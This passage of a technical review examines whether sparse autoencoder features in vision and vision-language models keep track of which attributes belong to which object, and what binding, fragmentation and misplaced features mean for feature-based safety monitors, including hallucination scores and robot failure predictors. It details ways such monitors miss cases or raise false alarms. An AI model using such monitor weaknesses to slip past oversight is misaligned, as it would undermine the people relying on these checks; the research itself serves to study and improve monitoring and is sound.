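The two scenes then become $(r+s)+A(b+c)$ and $(b+s)+A(r+c)$, which differ unless $A$ leaves $r-b$ unchanged. If $A$ is a random rotation in a high-dimensional space, $r$ and $Ar$ are almost at right angles, so an SAE will probably learn them as separate features. In general, the SAE finds $2m$ features for $m$ concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates "echo" features. A scheme with three places gives three copies of every concept.

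The echoes contain the binding information. "Red" and "square" from the first place belong together, and so do "blue" and "circle" from the second. But someone who names features by their top images will call both $r$ and $Ar$ "red", and may treat the second as redundant. If the monitor then merges everything called "red" into one signal, it throws away the difference that separated the scenes. To avoid this, it would have to know which features share a place. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a test for this: if one linear map turns many features into their apparent duplicates, that would be strong evidence for echoes. (They also expect echoes to widen the gap between features that predict a behaviour and features that control it.)

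Binding by reference is harder to detect. It marks the attributes of each object with a shared tag, like the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models. If the tags for two objects are $k_1$ and $k_2$, a red square might appear as $r+k_1$ and $s+k_1$, and a blue circle as $b+k_2$ and $c+k_2$. Only the match between tags matters, so a model could use different tags for every scene. An SAE trained on such vectors would find no recurring pattern in the tags, and might leave them in the reconstruction error or spread them over features that no label fits.

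Wattenberg and Viégas call all of this conjecture based on idealised cases. The position tags that Assouel and colleagues found in a vision-language model are more regular than the worst case. An SAE could plausibly learn an "upper left" feature, and someone could name it by looking at where the patches that activate it most lie in their images. The label would seem irrelevant to danger, but the monitor would need it to match the token that contains "knife" with the one that contains "child".

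Wattenberg and Viégas also propose training dictionaries on the differences between tokens. In the example, subtracting two tokens from the same object cancels their shared tag, since $(r+k_1)-(s+k_1)=r-s$, while subtracting tokens from different objects leaves an extra term, $k_1-k_2$. A dictionary of differences might therefore represent "same object" even if a dictionary of tokens doesn't.

### Known attributes in new combinations

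A monitor for unusual scenes also needs its features to work when familiar attributes occur in new combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Each example started as a list of concept strengths, nearly all of them zero. To imitate superposition, a random matrix compressed the list into a vector with fewer entries than there were concepts. Whenever the first concept was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. It is as if every red object were a square or triangle in training and a circle or star in the test. A simple classifier then used each method's code to predict whether the first concept was strong.

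A linear classifier on the raw vectors can learn a shortcut from attributes that usually appear together, then fail when the combinations change. SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over the raw vectors at any problem size, although an SAE is supposed to avoid this shortcut by recovering the concepts themselves.

The researchers compared this with FISTA, an older algorithm that computes a code for each vector separately. It starts with a guess and repeatedly reduces the reconstruction error while setting weak activations to zero. An SAE's encoder instead produces its code in a single pass, using a rule it learned in training. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes let the classifier reach about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the vectors still contained the information the classifier needed.

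An SAE could fail because its encoder computes poor codes or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with the FISTA algorithm, starting it either from zero or from the SAE's own code. Neither version recovered the concepts meaningfully better than the original encoder. FISTA had succeeded with the true dictionary, and the SAEs' directions were far from the true ones, so the researchers attribute the failure to the dictionary.

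That is convincing for a finished SAE, where a better encoder comes too late to help. But a crude encoder may still cause a worse dictionary during training, because an SAE learns the two together. When the researchers used FISTA while learning the dictionary as well, the results depended on the number of concepts. With up to 500 concepts, accuracy on new combinations was 92%, against 83% for the linear classifier. With 100 concepts, about 1,000 training examples were enough to recover the concepts almost perfectly, while SAEs never matched that however much data they had. But with 10,000 concepts, which is still smaller than most real dictionaries, the FISTA dictionary was poor too, scoring about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means perfect recovery.

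The team also compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Across eight text-classification tasks, classifiers averaged 95.8% with the FISTA codes, 95.6% with raw activations and 94.6% with TopK SAE codes. The team didn't hold back any combinations in these tasks, so the results show that the method is practical at this scale but don't test whether it handles new combinations better.

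None of this tests binding. The true dictionary recovers which concepts are in a vector, so even a perfect answer for $r+b+s+c$ lists the same four attributes for both scenes. The experiment casts doubt on the earlier step of inferring objects from features. A "knife" feature learned mostly from pictures of adults in kitchens may respond partly to the adult or the kitchen, which would do the most harm when the picture shows a child with a knife.

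### What the quadratic signal implies for an SAE

A linear probe recovered only 0.8% of the conditional binding information from DINOv2's summary token, but an SAE may preserve more. Its encoder also takes weighted sums, but it applies a threshold to each one. A classifier that reads thousands of these thresholded features is therefore a small neural network, which can do much more than a linear probe.

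Suppose a summary vector has two entries, $u$ and $v$, each either +1 or −1, and the scene contains a red square and a blue circle when the signs agree, and the swapped pairs when they differ. No weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ separates the two cases. Two thresholded features do:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-u-v-1) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u = v\\ 0 & \text{if } u\neq v.\end{cases}$$

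These features point along the diagonals of a square, like the combined features in the LessWrong experiment. Sparse training can therefore turn a quadratic signal into one that a simple monitor can read. It is much less certain that this happens in a real summary token. Each of those ColorShape pictures has 18 objects, so a single vector contains 18 overlapping pairings, and nothing in the SAE's loss specifically favours features that separate them.

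There are limits on how much the code can lose. With $O$ as the list of objects in the scene, $x$ as the model's vector, $f(x)$ as the code and $\hat{x}$ as the reconstruction,

$$I(O;\hat{x}) \;\le\; I(O;f(x)) \;\le\; I(O;x).$$

As with the layers of a model, neither the encoder nor the decoder can add binding information. If the reconstruction were perfect, all three quantities would be equal and the code would contain every pairing the model had. Real reconstructions are imperfect, and squared error measures how much is missing regardless of its importance. An SAE that explains 90% of the variation in its input could still lose most of the binding signal if that signal lies in the other 10%.

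A sparse code may also preserve a pairing that no single feature represents. The strong result for patch tokens, 94.1%, came from a probe that chose which tokens to read and then multiplied parts of their average. A monitor that checks one named feature at a time does neither. The quadratic result is therefore a reason to doubt such monitors, but it was measured on raw activations, and extending it to SAE codes is an inference.

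Nobody seems to have published the direct measurement. The experiment on graded features comes closest, but it concerns the order of two items in a toy model. Huang and colleagues' method would need little change to fill the gap, using the same pictures and three comparisons:

| Comparison | What a drop in binding information would mean |
|---|---|
| Raw patch tokens and their sparse codes, with equally strong probes | The SAE lost pairings that the model had |
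| A strong probe on the codes and the best single feature for each object type | The code has the pairings, but no feature shows one by itself |
| Separate patch codes and pooled codes | Pooling lost the pairings |

The SAE should be trained on similar pictures, since a dictionary learned only from photographs might fail on coloured shapes for reasons unrelated to binding. A full quadratic probe on a code with 24,576 entries has about 600 million weights for every object type, and would overfit on the 39,200 training pictures that Huang and colleagues used. It would be easier to probe the reconstruction, which has only as many entries as the original vector. Finding the pairings there would establish that the code contains them, but failing to find them would not show that they are missing, because the decoder can blur information that the code contains.

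## Whether dictionary features cover whole objects or fragments

A rule such as "child AND knife" works only if the "child" feature is active on children and the "knife" feature on knives. Researchers have begun to check this by comparing the patches where a feature is active with outlines of the objects in photographs. Some features cover whole objects, while others miss patches inside the object, follow only its edge, or are active in a different part of the picture.

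Coverage and individuation both matter to a monitor and are easy to confuse. Coverage means that a "child" feature is active on all of a child's patches and on few others. Individuation means that the codes also distinguish that child from another child standing next to them. If a feature is active on every patch of two children holding hands, its coverage is perfect, but its map shows them as a single region. Almost all the published measurements concern coverage.

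### Why the usual loss permits holes

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace part of the problem to the training loss. For an image with $p$ patches, an ordinary SAE's loss is a sum with one term per patch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{p}\Big(\lVert x_i - z_i D\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z_i\rVert_1\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation vector of patch $i$, $z_i$ is its sparse code, and $D$ is the dictionary, so $z_i D$ is the reconstruction. Shuffling the patches while keeping each code with its patch only reorders the terms of the sum. The vectors from a photograph of a child therefore give the same loss in their original positions as they do scattered at random over the grid.

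Suppose six patches in a row show one child, and features A and B would each reconstruct any of them equally well. The three codes below then have the same loss. The last column adds up the squared differences between the codes of neighbouring patches when every activation is 1. The ordinary loss doesn't include this sum.

| Active feature on patches 1 to 6 | Result | Differences between neighbours |
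|---|---|---|
| A A A A A A | One feature covers the child | 0 |
| A A A B B B | Two features split the child | 2 |
| A B A A B A | Both features have holes | 8 |

Training with this loss amounts to assuming that each patch's code is statistically independent of its neighbours' codes. Mencattini and colleagues found that DINOv2's activations don't fit this assumption. A patch's neighbours predict its vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image, and from the first layer to the last, nearby patches are more similar than distant ones.

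This argument shows that the loss permits holes, but not that it causes them. Neighbouring patches have similar vectors, and an encoder gives similar vectors similar codes, so much of a feature's map will be contiguous. Holes can still appear where a small difference between vectors has a large effect on their codes. In a TopK SAE that keeps 16 features per patch, a "child" feature might rank 16th on one patch and 17th on the next. It is then active on the first and exactly zero on the second, though the vectors hardly differ, and the gap does not raise the loss.

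Mencattini and colleagues give a second cause, which is that an SAE can use only a few features per patch. Under this limit, the dictionary that reconstructs the vectors best may have features that mix several concepts, and pieces of a concept can be more useful for reconstruction than the whole concept.

### Adding neighbours to the loss

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the code of each patch into two parts, $z_i = s_i + r_i$. The smooth part $s_i$ describes what the patch shares with its neighbours, and the local part $r_i$ describes what is particular to it. On a wall with a thin pole in front of it, the smooth part would represent the wall and the local part the pole. For one image, Spatial-SAE minimises

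$$\begin{aligned}
&\tfrac12\sum_i\lVert x_i-(s_i+r_i)D\rVert^2+\lambda_S\sum_i\lVert s_i\rVert_1+\lambda_R\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert_1\\
&\quad+\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{\{i,j\}}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2+\kappa\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert^2-\sum_{\{i,j\}}\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line combines the usual reconstruction error and sparsity terms. In the second line, the pairs $\{i,j\}$ are neighbouring patches, which are at most two steps apart on the grid in the photograph experiments. The first sum in the brackets penalizes differences between neighbouring smooth codes. The last sum has a minus sign, so it rewards differences between neighbouring local codes, and the constant $\kappa$ is just large enough to stop that reward from growing without limit. The weight $\mu$ scales the bracketed terms. If $\mu$ is zero, the loss no longer depends on which patches are neighbours.

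The encoder follows the same division:

1. It collects the vectors of the neighbouring patches, leaving out the patch itself.
2. It combines them with attention into a smooth code for the patch.
3. It subtracts the reconstruction from the smooth code from the patch's actual vector.
4. It encodes what remains as the local code.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on artificial data whose true concepts were known. They report better concept recovery in 288 of 300 settings, an average win rate of 96% across four kinds of SAE, with 300 matched comparisons for each. With TopK, Spatial-SAE had better concept recovery but worse reconstruction in every comparison.

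The neighbour terms are only part of the reason for the 288 wins. In these artificial tests, Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the data as separate inputs, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. A version with the separate inputs but without the neighbour terms beat the ordinary SAE in 98% to 99% of the 159 settings used to compare the components. Adding the neighbour terms improved results further in 91% to 96% of those settings at the lowest weight tested, and in 64% to 79% at the highest. The largest and most reliable gain therefore came from the separate inputs, which no one has for a real model.

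The tests on DINOv2 are more informative, because there the encoder had to work out the split by itself. The photographs came from ADE20K, and both kinds of SAE had 3,072 features, about 16 of them active on each patch. These are the results for TopK:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the best feature and each class (normalized F1) | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| Region coherence | 15.5 | 25.9 |
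| Variation explained by the reconstruction | 70.4% | 52.4% |

To get the match score, the researchers picked, for each class such as "painting" or "staircase", the feature whose active patches best fitted the class's outlines. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number. If a class occupies 100 patches, and a feature is active on 60 of them and on 20 others, its F1 is $2\cdot 60/(2\cdot 60+20+40)\approx 0.67$. They then divided the feature's F1 by that of a linear classifier trained on the raw vectors, so 57.5 means the best single feature reached 57.5% of the classifier's score on average. They calculated each score only from images that contain the class, so a "knife" feature's score would not fall if the feature were also active in kitchens without knives.

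Region coherence measures how much more similar two patches' whole codes are when the patches lie in the same region than when they lie in different regions, for pairs the same distance apart. An AI model that was not told which SAE produced each activation map also rated Spatial-SAE's maps higher, for all four kinds of SAE.

Smoothing alone doesn't explain the better match. When the researchers applied the smoothness penalty to an undivided code, the match score was about 6 points lower than with the two-part code at the same weight. The two-part code's advantage disappeared at ten times that weight, so it depends on careful tuning.

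Spatial-SAE's reconstruction is much worse, and this accounts for much of its gain. An ordinary TopK SAE also matches object classes better when its reconstruction is worse. Reducing its active features per patch from 256 to 8 raised its match score from 48.0 to 58.0 and lowered the explained variation from 91.2% to 61.1%. Spatial-SAE with 64 active features also explained 61.1% and scored 61.0, only 3 points more. With 256 active features, it explained 69.1% and scored 57.3, about the same as an ordinary SAE with 16. Its advantage is therefore clear for a fixed number of active features, but much smaller or absent for a fixed quality of reconstruction. Mencattini and colleagues would reply that interpretability is the goal and reconstruction is secondary, which is reasonable for someone who wants to browse features. A monitor's designer has more reason to worry, because the missing variation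 could include the pairings of attributes and objects.

The missing information is mostly fine detail. The ordinary SAE's lead in explained variation grew from 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image to 0.37 for patterns that change from one patch to the next. The paper describes those fast-changing patterns as "where concepts do not live". That is fair for grass and ceilings, but a knife in a small photograph may cover only two or three patches. The match score can't show whether this loss affects such objects, because it excludes every class that the linear classifier failed to find reliably, and those classes probably include many small objects.

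Spatial-SAE doesn't solve the problem of telling individual objects apart either, and may make it harder. The outlines in these tests mark classes, not single objects, so a feature that covers two neighbouring children as one region gets a full score. Suppose the six patches in the earlier example show two children, three patches each. The best code for a monitor would be A A A B B B, which gives each child a different feature. But its neighbour penalty is 2, while the penalty for A A A A A A, which merges the children, is 0. The penalty is the same whether the boundary between A and B cuts one child in half or separates two children. Only the reconstruction term can favour keeping the children separate, and only if their token vectors differ enough.

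### Features that are active away from the object

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found features whose maps are in the wrong place, not just incomplete. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2's base version using 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, with an average of 8 features active per token. They also required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, because ordinary SAEs tend to learn different features from one training run to the next. The reconstruction explained more than 88% of the variation.

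This version of DINOv2 has four register tokens. They are extra learned vectors that, like the summary token, don't belong to any patch. They are meant to give the model somewhere to keep information about the whole image, which it might otherwise store in background patches.

Fel and colleagues looked at which features contribute most to a linear classifier of ImageNet classes. For many classes, the top few include a feature that is active almost everywhere except on the object. They call these "Elsewhere" features and show examples for rabbits, foxes and cats. The Elsewhere feature for rabbits disappears when the researchers mask the rabbit, whereas a simple background feature would stay active. Its activation on a patch therefore means roughly that the image contains a rabbit, but not in that patch.

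Someone naming this feature from its top images would see rabbits and call it "rabbit". That name would be harmless in a monitor that only checks whether a rabbit is present, but wrong at nearly every patch in a monitor that uses locations. The feature also can't separate two neighbouring rabbits, because it would be inactive on both. Such features appeared even in a model with registers, which should have reduced the need to store global information in the background.

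For segmentation, where a linear classifier labels each patch with a class, the 50 most important features were instead all active along contours, for instance on limbs or the edges of ears and towers. Their directions were also more similar to one another than those of random features. If the dictionary represented a child mainly through such features, the child would appear in the code as an outline with little inside it.

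Contour features could in principle help tell objects apart, since a region that merges two children lacks a line between them. But the task was to label classes, which doesn't require a boundary between two objects of the same class, and Fel and colleagues didn't test whether the features are active at such boundaries. Even if they are, a contour feature on a patch shows that an edge passes through it, not which child is on which side. A reader of these features would still have to join the contour patches into closed outlines.

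Hundreds of features were active only on the register tokens, and just one was active only on the summary token. The register features respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, reflections in water or lens distortion. They have no location, so they aren't evidence about any one object, but a monitor that pools over all tokens would mix them with the other features. They may also be harder to capture. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), SAEs trained only on register tokens, or only on the abnormally long patch vectors found in models without registers, reproduced the directions of their input vectors less well than SAEs trained on all tokens.

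The most useful finding for telling objects apart may be that some features encode position. Three features were active throughout the dataset, and they indicate whether a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Others were active only in a narrow band of positions. Combining "child" with "left" and "right" would separate two children on opposite sides of a photograph, but not two children who are both on the left. Vision-language models seem to use position in a similar way to look objects up.

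### Local and global features in CLIP

Labels don't show whether a feature describes its own patch or the whole image. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, developed a test for this called the Contextual Dependency Score. They enlarge a photograph to one patch wider and taller than CLIP's input, then take one crop from the top left and one from the bottom right. Where the crops overlap, each patch in one has a partner with identical pixels in the other. The paired patches differ only in their position in the grid and the strip of context at the edges of the crops.

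A feature that describes the content of its patch should stay on the same content in both crops. The score measures how far its activation moves:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5\,(p-1)\sqrt{2}}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\,M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big).$$

The activation maps of feature $j$ on the two crops of photograph $m$ are $M^{(m)}_{j,1}$ and $M^{(m)}_{j,2}$, each scaled to sum to 1. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance that activation has to travel to turn one map into the other. The number of patches along one side of the image is $p$, so dividing by $(p-1)\sqrt{2}$ expresses the distance as a fraction of the shared area's diagonal. The five photographs are the ones that activate the feature most.

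Most features had low scores, and a smaller group had high ones. Ro and colleagues drew a line between the two groups for each model. For the base version of CLIP the line was at 0.14, which means that the activation moved by about two and a half patches after a shift of only one. They then removed one group of features at a time from the patch vectors and trained linear classifiers to segment photographs:

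| CLIP version | Share of global features | Segmentation, all features | Without local features | Without global features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 29% | 25.9 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| Large | 15% | 26.7 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
| Large, 336-pixel images | 32% | 24.9 | 15.5 | 24.0 |

The segmentation figures give the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions. They suggest that the local features contain most of the information needed to tell what is where. But the comparison isn't quite even, because there are two to six times as many local features as global ones, and on ordinary patches of the base model the local features' activation was about 19 times as strong. Removing the local features therefore takes away far more of the vector. Removing equal amounts of each would be a fairer test.

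The global features were concentrated on a few patches with abnormally long vectors, often in plain background. Shifting the image by one patch changed which patches had the long vectors. A monitor that uses a global feature's location may therefore give different results for two nearly identical crops of the same photograph.

A low score makes a feature's location more trustworthy, but it doesn't measure how much of an object the feature covers. A feature that is always active on a child's shoes and never on the rest of the child would get a low score. So would one that covers two neighbouring children as a single region. And because the maps are scaled to add up to 1, a feature could become much weaker after the shift without changing its score.

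### Active patches and the patches that drive them

Even when a feature has a stable location, the patch where it is active may not contain the evidence for it, because self-attention mixes information across patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced a feature's activation on one token back through the SAE and the layers of CLIP's large version to estimate how much each image patch contributed to it.

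Han and colleagues' main example is a feature they named "Despair". In one picture it was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the tracing pointed to some spilled pills. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to represent an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name.

To check that the traced patches matter, the researchers started with a blank image and added patches from the original in order of estimated importance. The feature's activation came back faster this way than when they first added the patches where the feature was most active. This held across the layers they tested, though the improvement was small for features that were already local. A blank image is an unusual input for CLIP, so the exact amounts may not carry over to whole photographs, but both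 orders started from the same blank image.

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand, looking for mismatched features, which are most active somewhere other than on their evidence. Before layer 9, the only mismatched features were tied to the summary token. At layer 22 of 24, about 14% of the features were mismatched. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 22%, and deciding what counts as a mismatch takes judgement. Ro and colleagues found a similar share of global features, 15%, in a CLIP model of the same size, but they used a different dictionary and criterion.

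The "Despair" feature is particularly relevant to binding because it responds to a combination of two objects. This makes it a kind of conjunctive feature, which would survive pooling. But Han and colleagues didn't test whether the pills have to be near the person who is frowning. If the feature is also active when one person frowns and someone else has spilled the pills, it indicates only that both are present. A feature named "child holding a knife" could have the same weakness. Tracing could show that the child and the knife both contributed to the feature, but a swap pair would be needed to show that the holding contributed too.

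The tracing could in principle help distinguish neighbouring objects of the same kind. If a "smiling child" feature is active on a patch of wall between two children, its causal patches might all lie on one child's face, which would show which child the activation came from. Each activation would need its own forward and backward pass through the model. The paper does not test this with two similar objects.

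### Evidence for features of whole objects

Other researchers have found features that fit objects well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained PatchSAE, a dictionary of 49,152 features, on the tokens from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's base version. They used each feature's activations over the patches as a rough outline of what it responds to. One "hen" feature was active on the hen in two pictures with different styles and backgrounds. Other features marked the yellow parts of one picture or the net in another.

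A match across two different styles is good evidence that the feature follows hens and not a texture or a background. But the researchers picked this example from the most active features, so it can't show how many features are as good. Some of PatchSAE's features cover parts, such as a dog's nose. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a nose is a real thing with a clear name. But a monitor meant to detect the whole dog would still have to group the nose with the other parts, which is the original grouping problem.

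PatchSAE summarises an image by counting the patches on which a feature is active. Two hens of ten patches each give the same count as one hen of twenty, so the count measures how much of the image hens cover, not how many hens there are.

What a feature covers also depends on its layer. In Lim, Choi and colleagues' *VisualScratchpad* (2026), several of the same researchers trained SAEs on six layers of the large version of CLIP. Features from early layers responded to colours and simple textures, middle layers to objects, and late layers to whole scenes. The researchers used layer 18 of 24 for their case studies because its features fitted objects best. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that misplaced features become common in the last layers. A designer who wants features that stay on their objects should probably avoid the final layers, even though many vision-language models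 take their image tokens from there.

*VisualScratchpad* also contains signs of fragmentation. The researchers warn that a concept can come back through a related feature after they switch off the first one, so they group features that behave alike and switch off the whole group. When shown a picture of an elderly person with a walking frame, LLaVA-NeXT wrongly answered that the person was sitting. The researchers had to remove features for chairs and sitting in two rounds before the answer changed to "standing". The concept was evidently spread over several features, even in the layer with the best object features.

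*CFM* (2026) gives similar evidence from a method designed to get clean regions. It describes CLIP's patch vectors as partly local but noisy, and smooths them before they reach the SAE, using DINO's information about which patches are alike. The resulting features cover coherent regions, which often correspond to parts of objects. Removing the noise therefore fills gaps within the regions but doesn't extend them from parts to whole objects.

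The largest test that uses outlines of individual objects comes from Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SegCompass*. SegCompass is a system that takes an instruction, reasons about it in words and then outlines the right objects. Its SAE has 65,536 features and takes the hidden states of a vision-language model as input. Lu and colleagues selected the top few percent of image tokens by SAE activation strength and measured how much of each object they covered. Coverage was well above that of randomly chosen tokens, although the SAE was trained without outlines. Tokens on objects also had more active features than background tokens.

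This shows that strong activations tend to fall on objects. It is weaker evidence that a single feature covers a whole object, because the test combines the activations of all features. If one feature covered a child's face, another the shirt and a third the shoes, the child would count as fully covered. Random tokens are also an easy baseline to beat, since choosing tokens near the centre of the picture, or tokens with a lot of visual detail, would probably beat it too.

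The coverage figure also doesn't test individuation, because the strongest tokens might cover two neighbouring people completely and both would count as successes. SegCompass as a whole does separate objects, but it uses other components to do so. It has up to six "slots", each of which produces a map for one object, and a decoder that turns the maps into outlines. Lu and colleagues trained the slots and the decoder on the true outlines of individual objects. The slots search image features from SAM, a separate model built for segmentation, and not from the SAE. Good outlines from SegCompass are therefore little evidence that its sparse features keep neighbours apart.

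### Two neighbours of the same kind

None of these experiments measured whether a dictionary separates two touching objects of the same class. The simple workaround of treating each connected group of "child" patches as one child can undercount or overcount. Two children holding hands form a single group and count as one. If a gap in the feature's map or a table in front of a child splits the patches into two groups, that child counts as two. Closing the gaps with a smoothness penalty reduces overcounting but can make undercounting more common.

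Mencattini and colleagues' region coherence would need only a small change to provide the missing test. In photographs of two children, it could compare pairs of patches from the same child with pairs from different children, rather than comparing patches from different classes. The patches in each pair should always be the same distance apart. A score near zero would mean that the codes are no more alike within a child than between the children. The researchers already used a version of COCO labelled by class, and COCO also has outlines of individual objects.

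There is reason to expect low scores, since a similar comparison of raw token vectors by Sabri and colleagues scored only slightly better than chance. An SAE can't add information to those vectors, though it could make the information they already contain easier to read.

This may matter less than it seems for the pictures of the adult and the child, since "adult" and "child" are different classes and a dictionary could have a feature for each. But if two children stand close together and one is holding a knife, even complete maps of "child" and "knife" won't show which child is holding it.

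## What binding errors do to a feature-based monitor

A monitor combines the activation maps of several features into a single verdict on a picture, and its error rate depends partly on the rule it uses to combine them.

### Three rules for the knife and the toy

We can treat the scene as a strip of six patches. When the adult has the knife, the patches show, from left to right, the adult, the knife, a wall, the toy, the child's hand and the child's face. When the child has the knife, the knife and the toy trade places. The "knife" feature is active only on the knife. The "child" feature is active on the child's hand and face, or only on the face if the dictionary splits the child into parts.

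A designer could require both features to be active anywhere in the image, on the same patch, or on the same object. With $c_p$ and $k_p$ as the activations of "child" and "knife" at patch $p$, each rule raises a flag if some group of patches $G$ satisfies

$$\max_{p\in G} c_p > t_c \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{p\in G} k_p > t_k.$$

The rules differ only in what counts as a group:

| Groups | Adult has the knife | Child has it, "child" active on hand and face | Child has it, "child" active on face only |
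|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | False alarm | Flag | Flag |
| Each single patch | No flag | Missed | Missed |
| Each pair of neighbouring patches | No flag | Flag | Missed |
| Each person with whatever they hold | No flag | Flag | Flag |

The same-patch rule misses the child holding a knife because the "child" and "knife" features are active on different patches. It would work if the child's hand and the knife's handle fell on one patch and both features were active there. Allowing neighbouring patches helps if the "child" feature extends to the hand, but it also brings back false alarms when an adult holding a knife stands right beside the child.

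The object rule separates the scenes even when "child" is active only on the face, because it needs just one active patch per feature in each group. Forming the groups is the hard part, because a sparse code lists the features on each patch but doesn't mark which patches belong together. Ordinary object outlines would be enough for "red AND square", which needs only an outline of the square, but they would put the child and the knife in different groups, so the rule would never flag a child holding a knife. Detecting that requires a group made up of a person and whatever that person is holding.

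### How many alarms are real

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor screens 10,000 images. Of these, 400 contain both a child and a knife, and the child is holding the knife in 20 of them. If the monitor detects each feature perfectly, the whole-image rule flags all 400. It catches every real case but also raises 380 false alarms, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 5%.

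Better features can't raise that figure. If each feature missed one object in ten, independently, the rule would flag about 324 images, about 16 of them correctly, and the precision would still be 5%. The problem is also hard to see in common summary scores. The whole-image rule classifies 96.2% of the images correctly and has an AUC of 0.98, because 9,600 of them lack a child or a knife and are easy to rule out.

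The other rules have to reject the 380 near misses, which outnumber the real cases by 19 to 1. Even a small error rate therefore matters (all numbers are again invented):

| Rule | Real cases flagged, of 20 | Near misses flagged, of 380 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| Same patch, missing most real cases | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Same person, right 90% of the time | 18 | 38 | 32% |
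| Same person, right 97% of the time | 19.4 | 11.4 | 63% |

Real collections can have similar proportions. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) used about 10,000 photographs of building sites, labeled for workers inside an excavator's operating radius. Seventy photographs show a worker inside the radius, and 654 show a worker and an excavator without this violation. Even with perfect "worker" and "excavator" features, the whole-image rule would have a precision of about 10%.

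Asking a vision-language model directly was hardly better. Zhou gave Qwen2.5-VL the 70 violations and 70 of the other photographs. The model answered "hazard" for 65 of the violations, but also for 62 of the photographs without one. If those 70 are typical of the 654, the model's precision on the full set would also be about 10%. A monitor that exactly reproduced the model's answers would have the same low precision.

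### What published monitors combine

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, use SAE features to detect hallucinated objects, which a vision-language model mentions although they aren't in the picture. Their SAE has some features reserved for image tokens, some reserved for text tokens, and some that both can activate. They score a response using only the shared features:

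$$\text{grounding score} = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}.$$

$S_T$ is the set of shared features active on at least one token of the response, and $S_V$ is the set active on at least one image token. The score is the share of the response's features that are also active somewhere in the image.

On 500 photographs from COCO, mentions of real objects had higher average support than mentions of hallucinated ones in all three models tested. This difference in averages doesn't show how often the score would misjudge a single mention. Liang and colleagues then used the score to choose training examples, not as a live monitor. They trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two responses to the same picture.

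Before training, 52.7% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions on one benchmark contained a hallucinated object. Training on preferences from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, lowered this to 43.7%, and training on the grounding score lowered it to 18.7%. Part of the gain may have come from the model saying less, because on another benchmark the share of real objects it mentioned fell from 51.8% to 48.0%. But when the candidate responses came from the model itself, training with either method led it to mention about the same share of real objects, and the grounding score still gave fewer hallucinations (23.0% against 42.3%).

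Those measures count hallucinated objects, so they miss attributes swapped between objects. Suppose the picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and the response describes "a blue square and a red circle". If the shared features are just the four attributes, all four are active in the image and the wrong response gets a perfect score. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested object errors. They say "a man feeding a horse" and "a horse feeding a man" might activate different features, since the model's hidden states depend on context, but leave testing this to future work.

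In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tried to predict whether a robot's attempt at a task would fail. They ran OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, 500 times on ten simulated household tasks. About half of the attempts succeeded. At each step, they averaged the activations over all image tokens and passed the average through an SAE with 2,048 features. They then averaged the SAE codes over the last 40 steps and used a linear classifier to predict the outcome from them. On held-out attempts, the classifier's AUC was 0.81, against 0.80 for a classifier on the raw activations.

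A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues restarted the simulation from saved states to estimate when recovery stopped being possible. Before that point, the AUC was 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with raw activations, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.62 to 0.79 and 0.57 to 0.74). At a low alarm threshold, the SAE version gave a timely warning for 88% of failures but raised an alarm in 64% of successful attempts. At a high threshold, those rates fell to 33% and 14%.

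A predictor could get some of this accuracy by recognising the task, because OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a desk organiser but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. But some features tracked failure across tasks. Of the 30 attempts that activated one such feature most strongly, 29 failed, and those failures came from four tasks.

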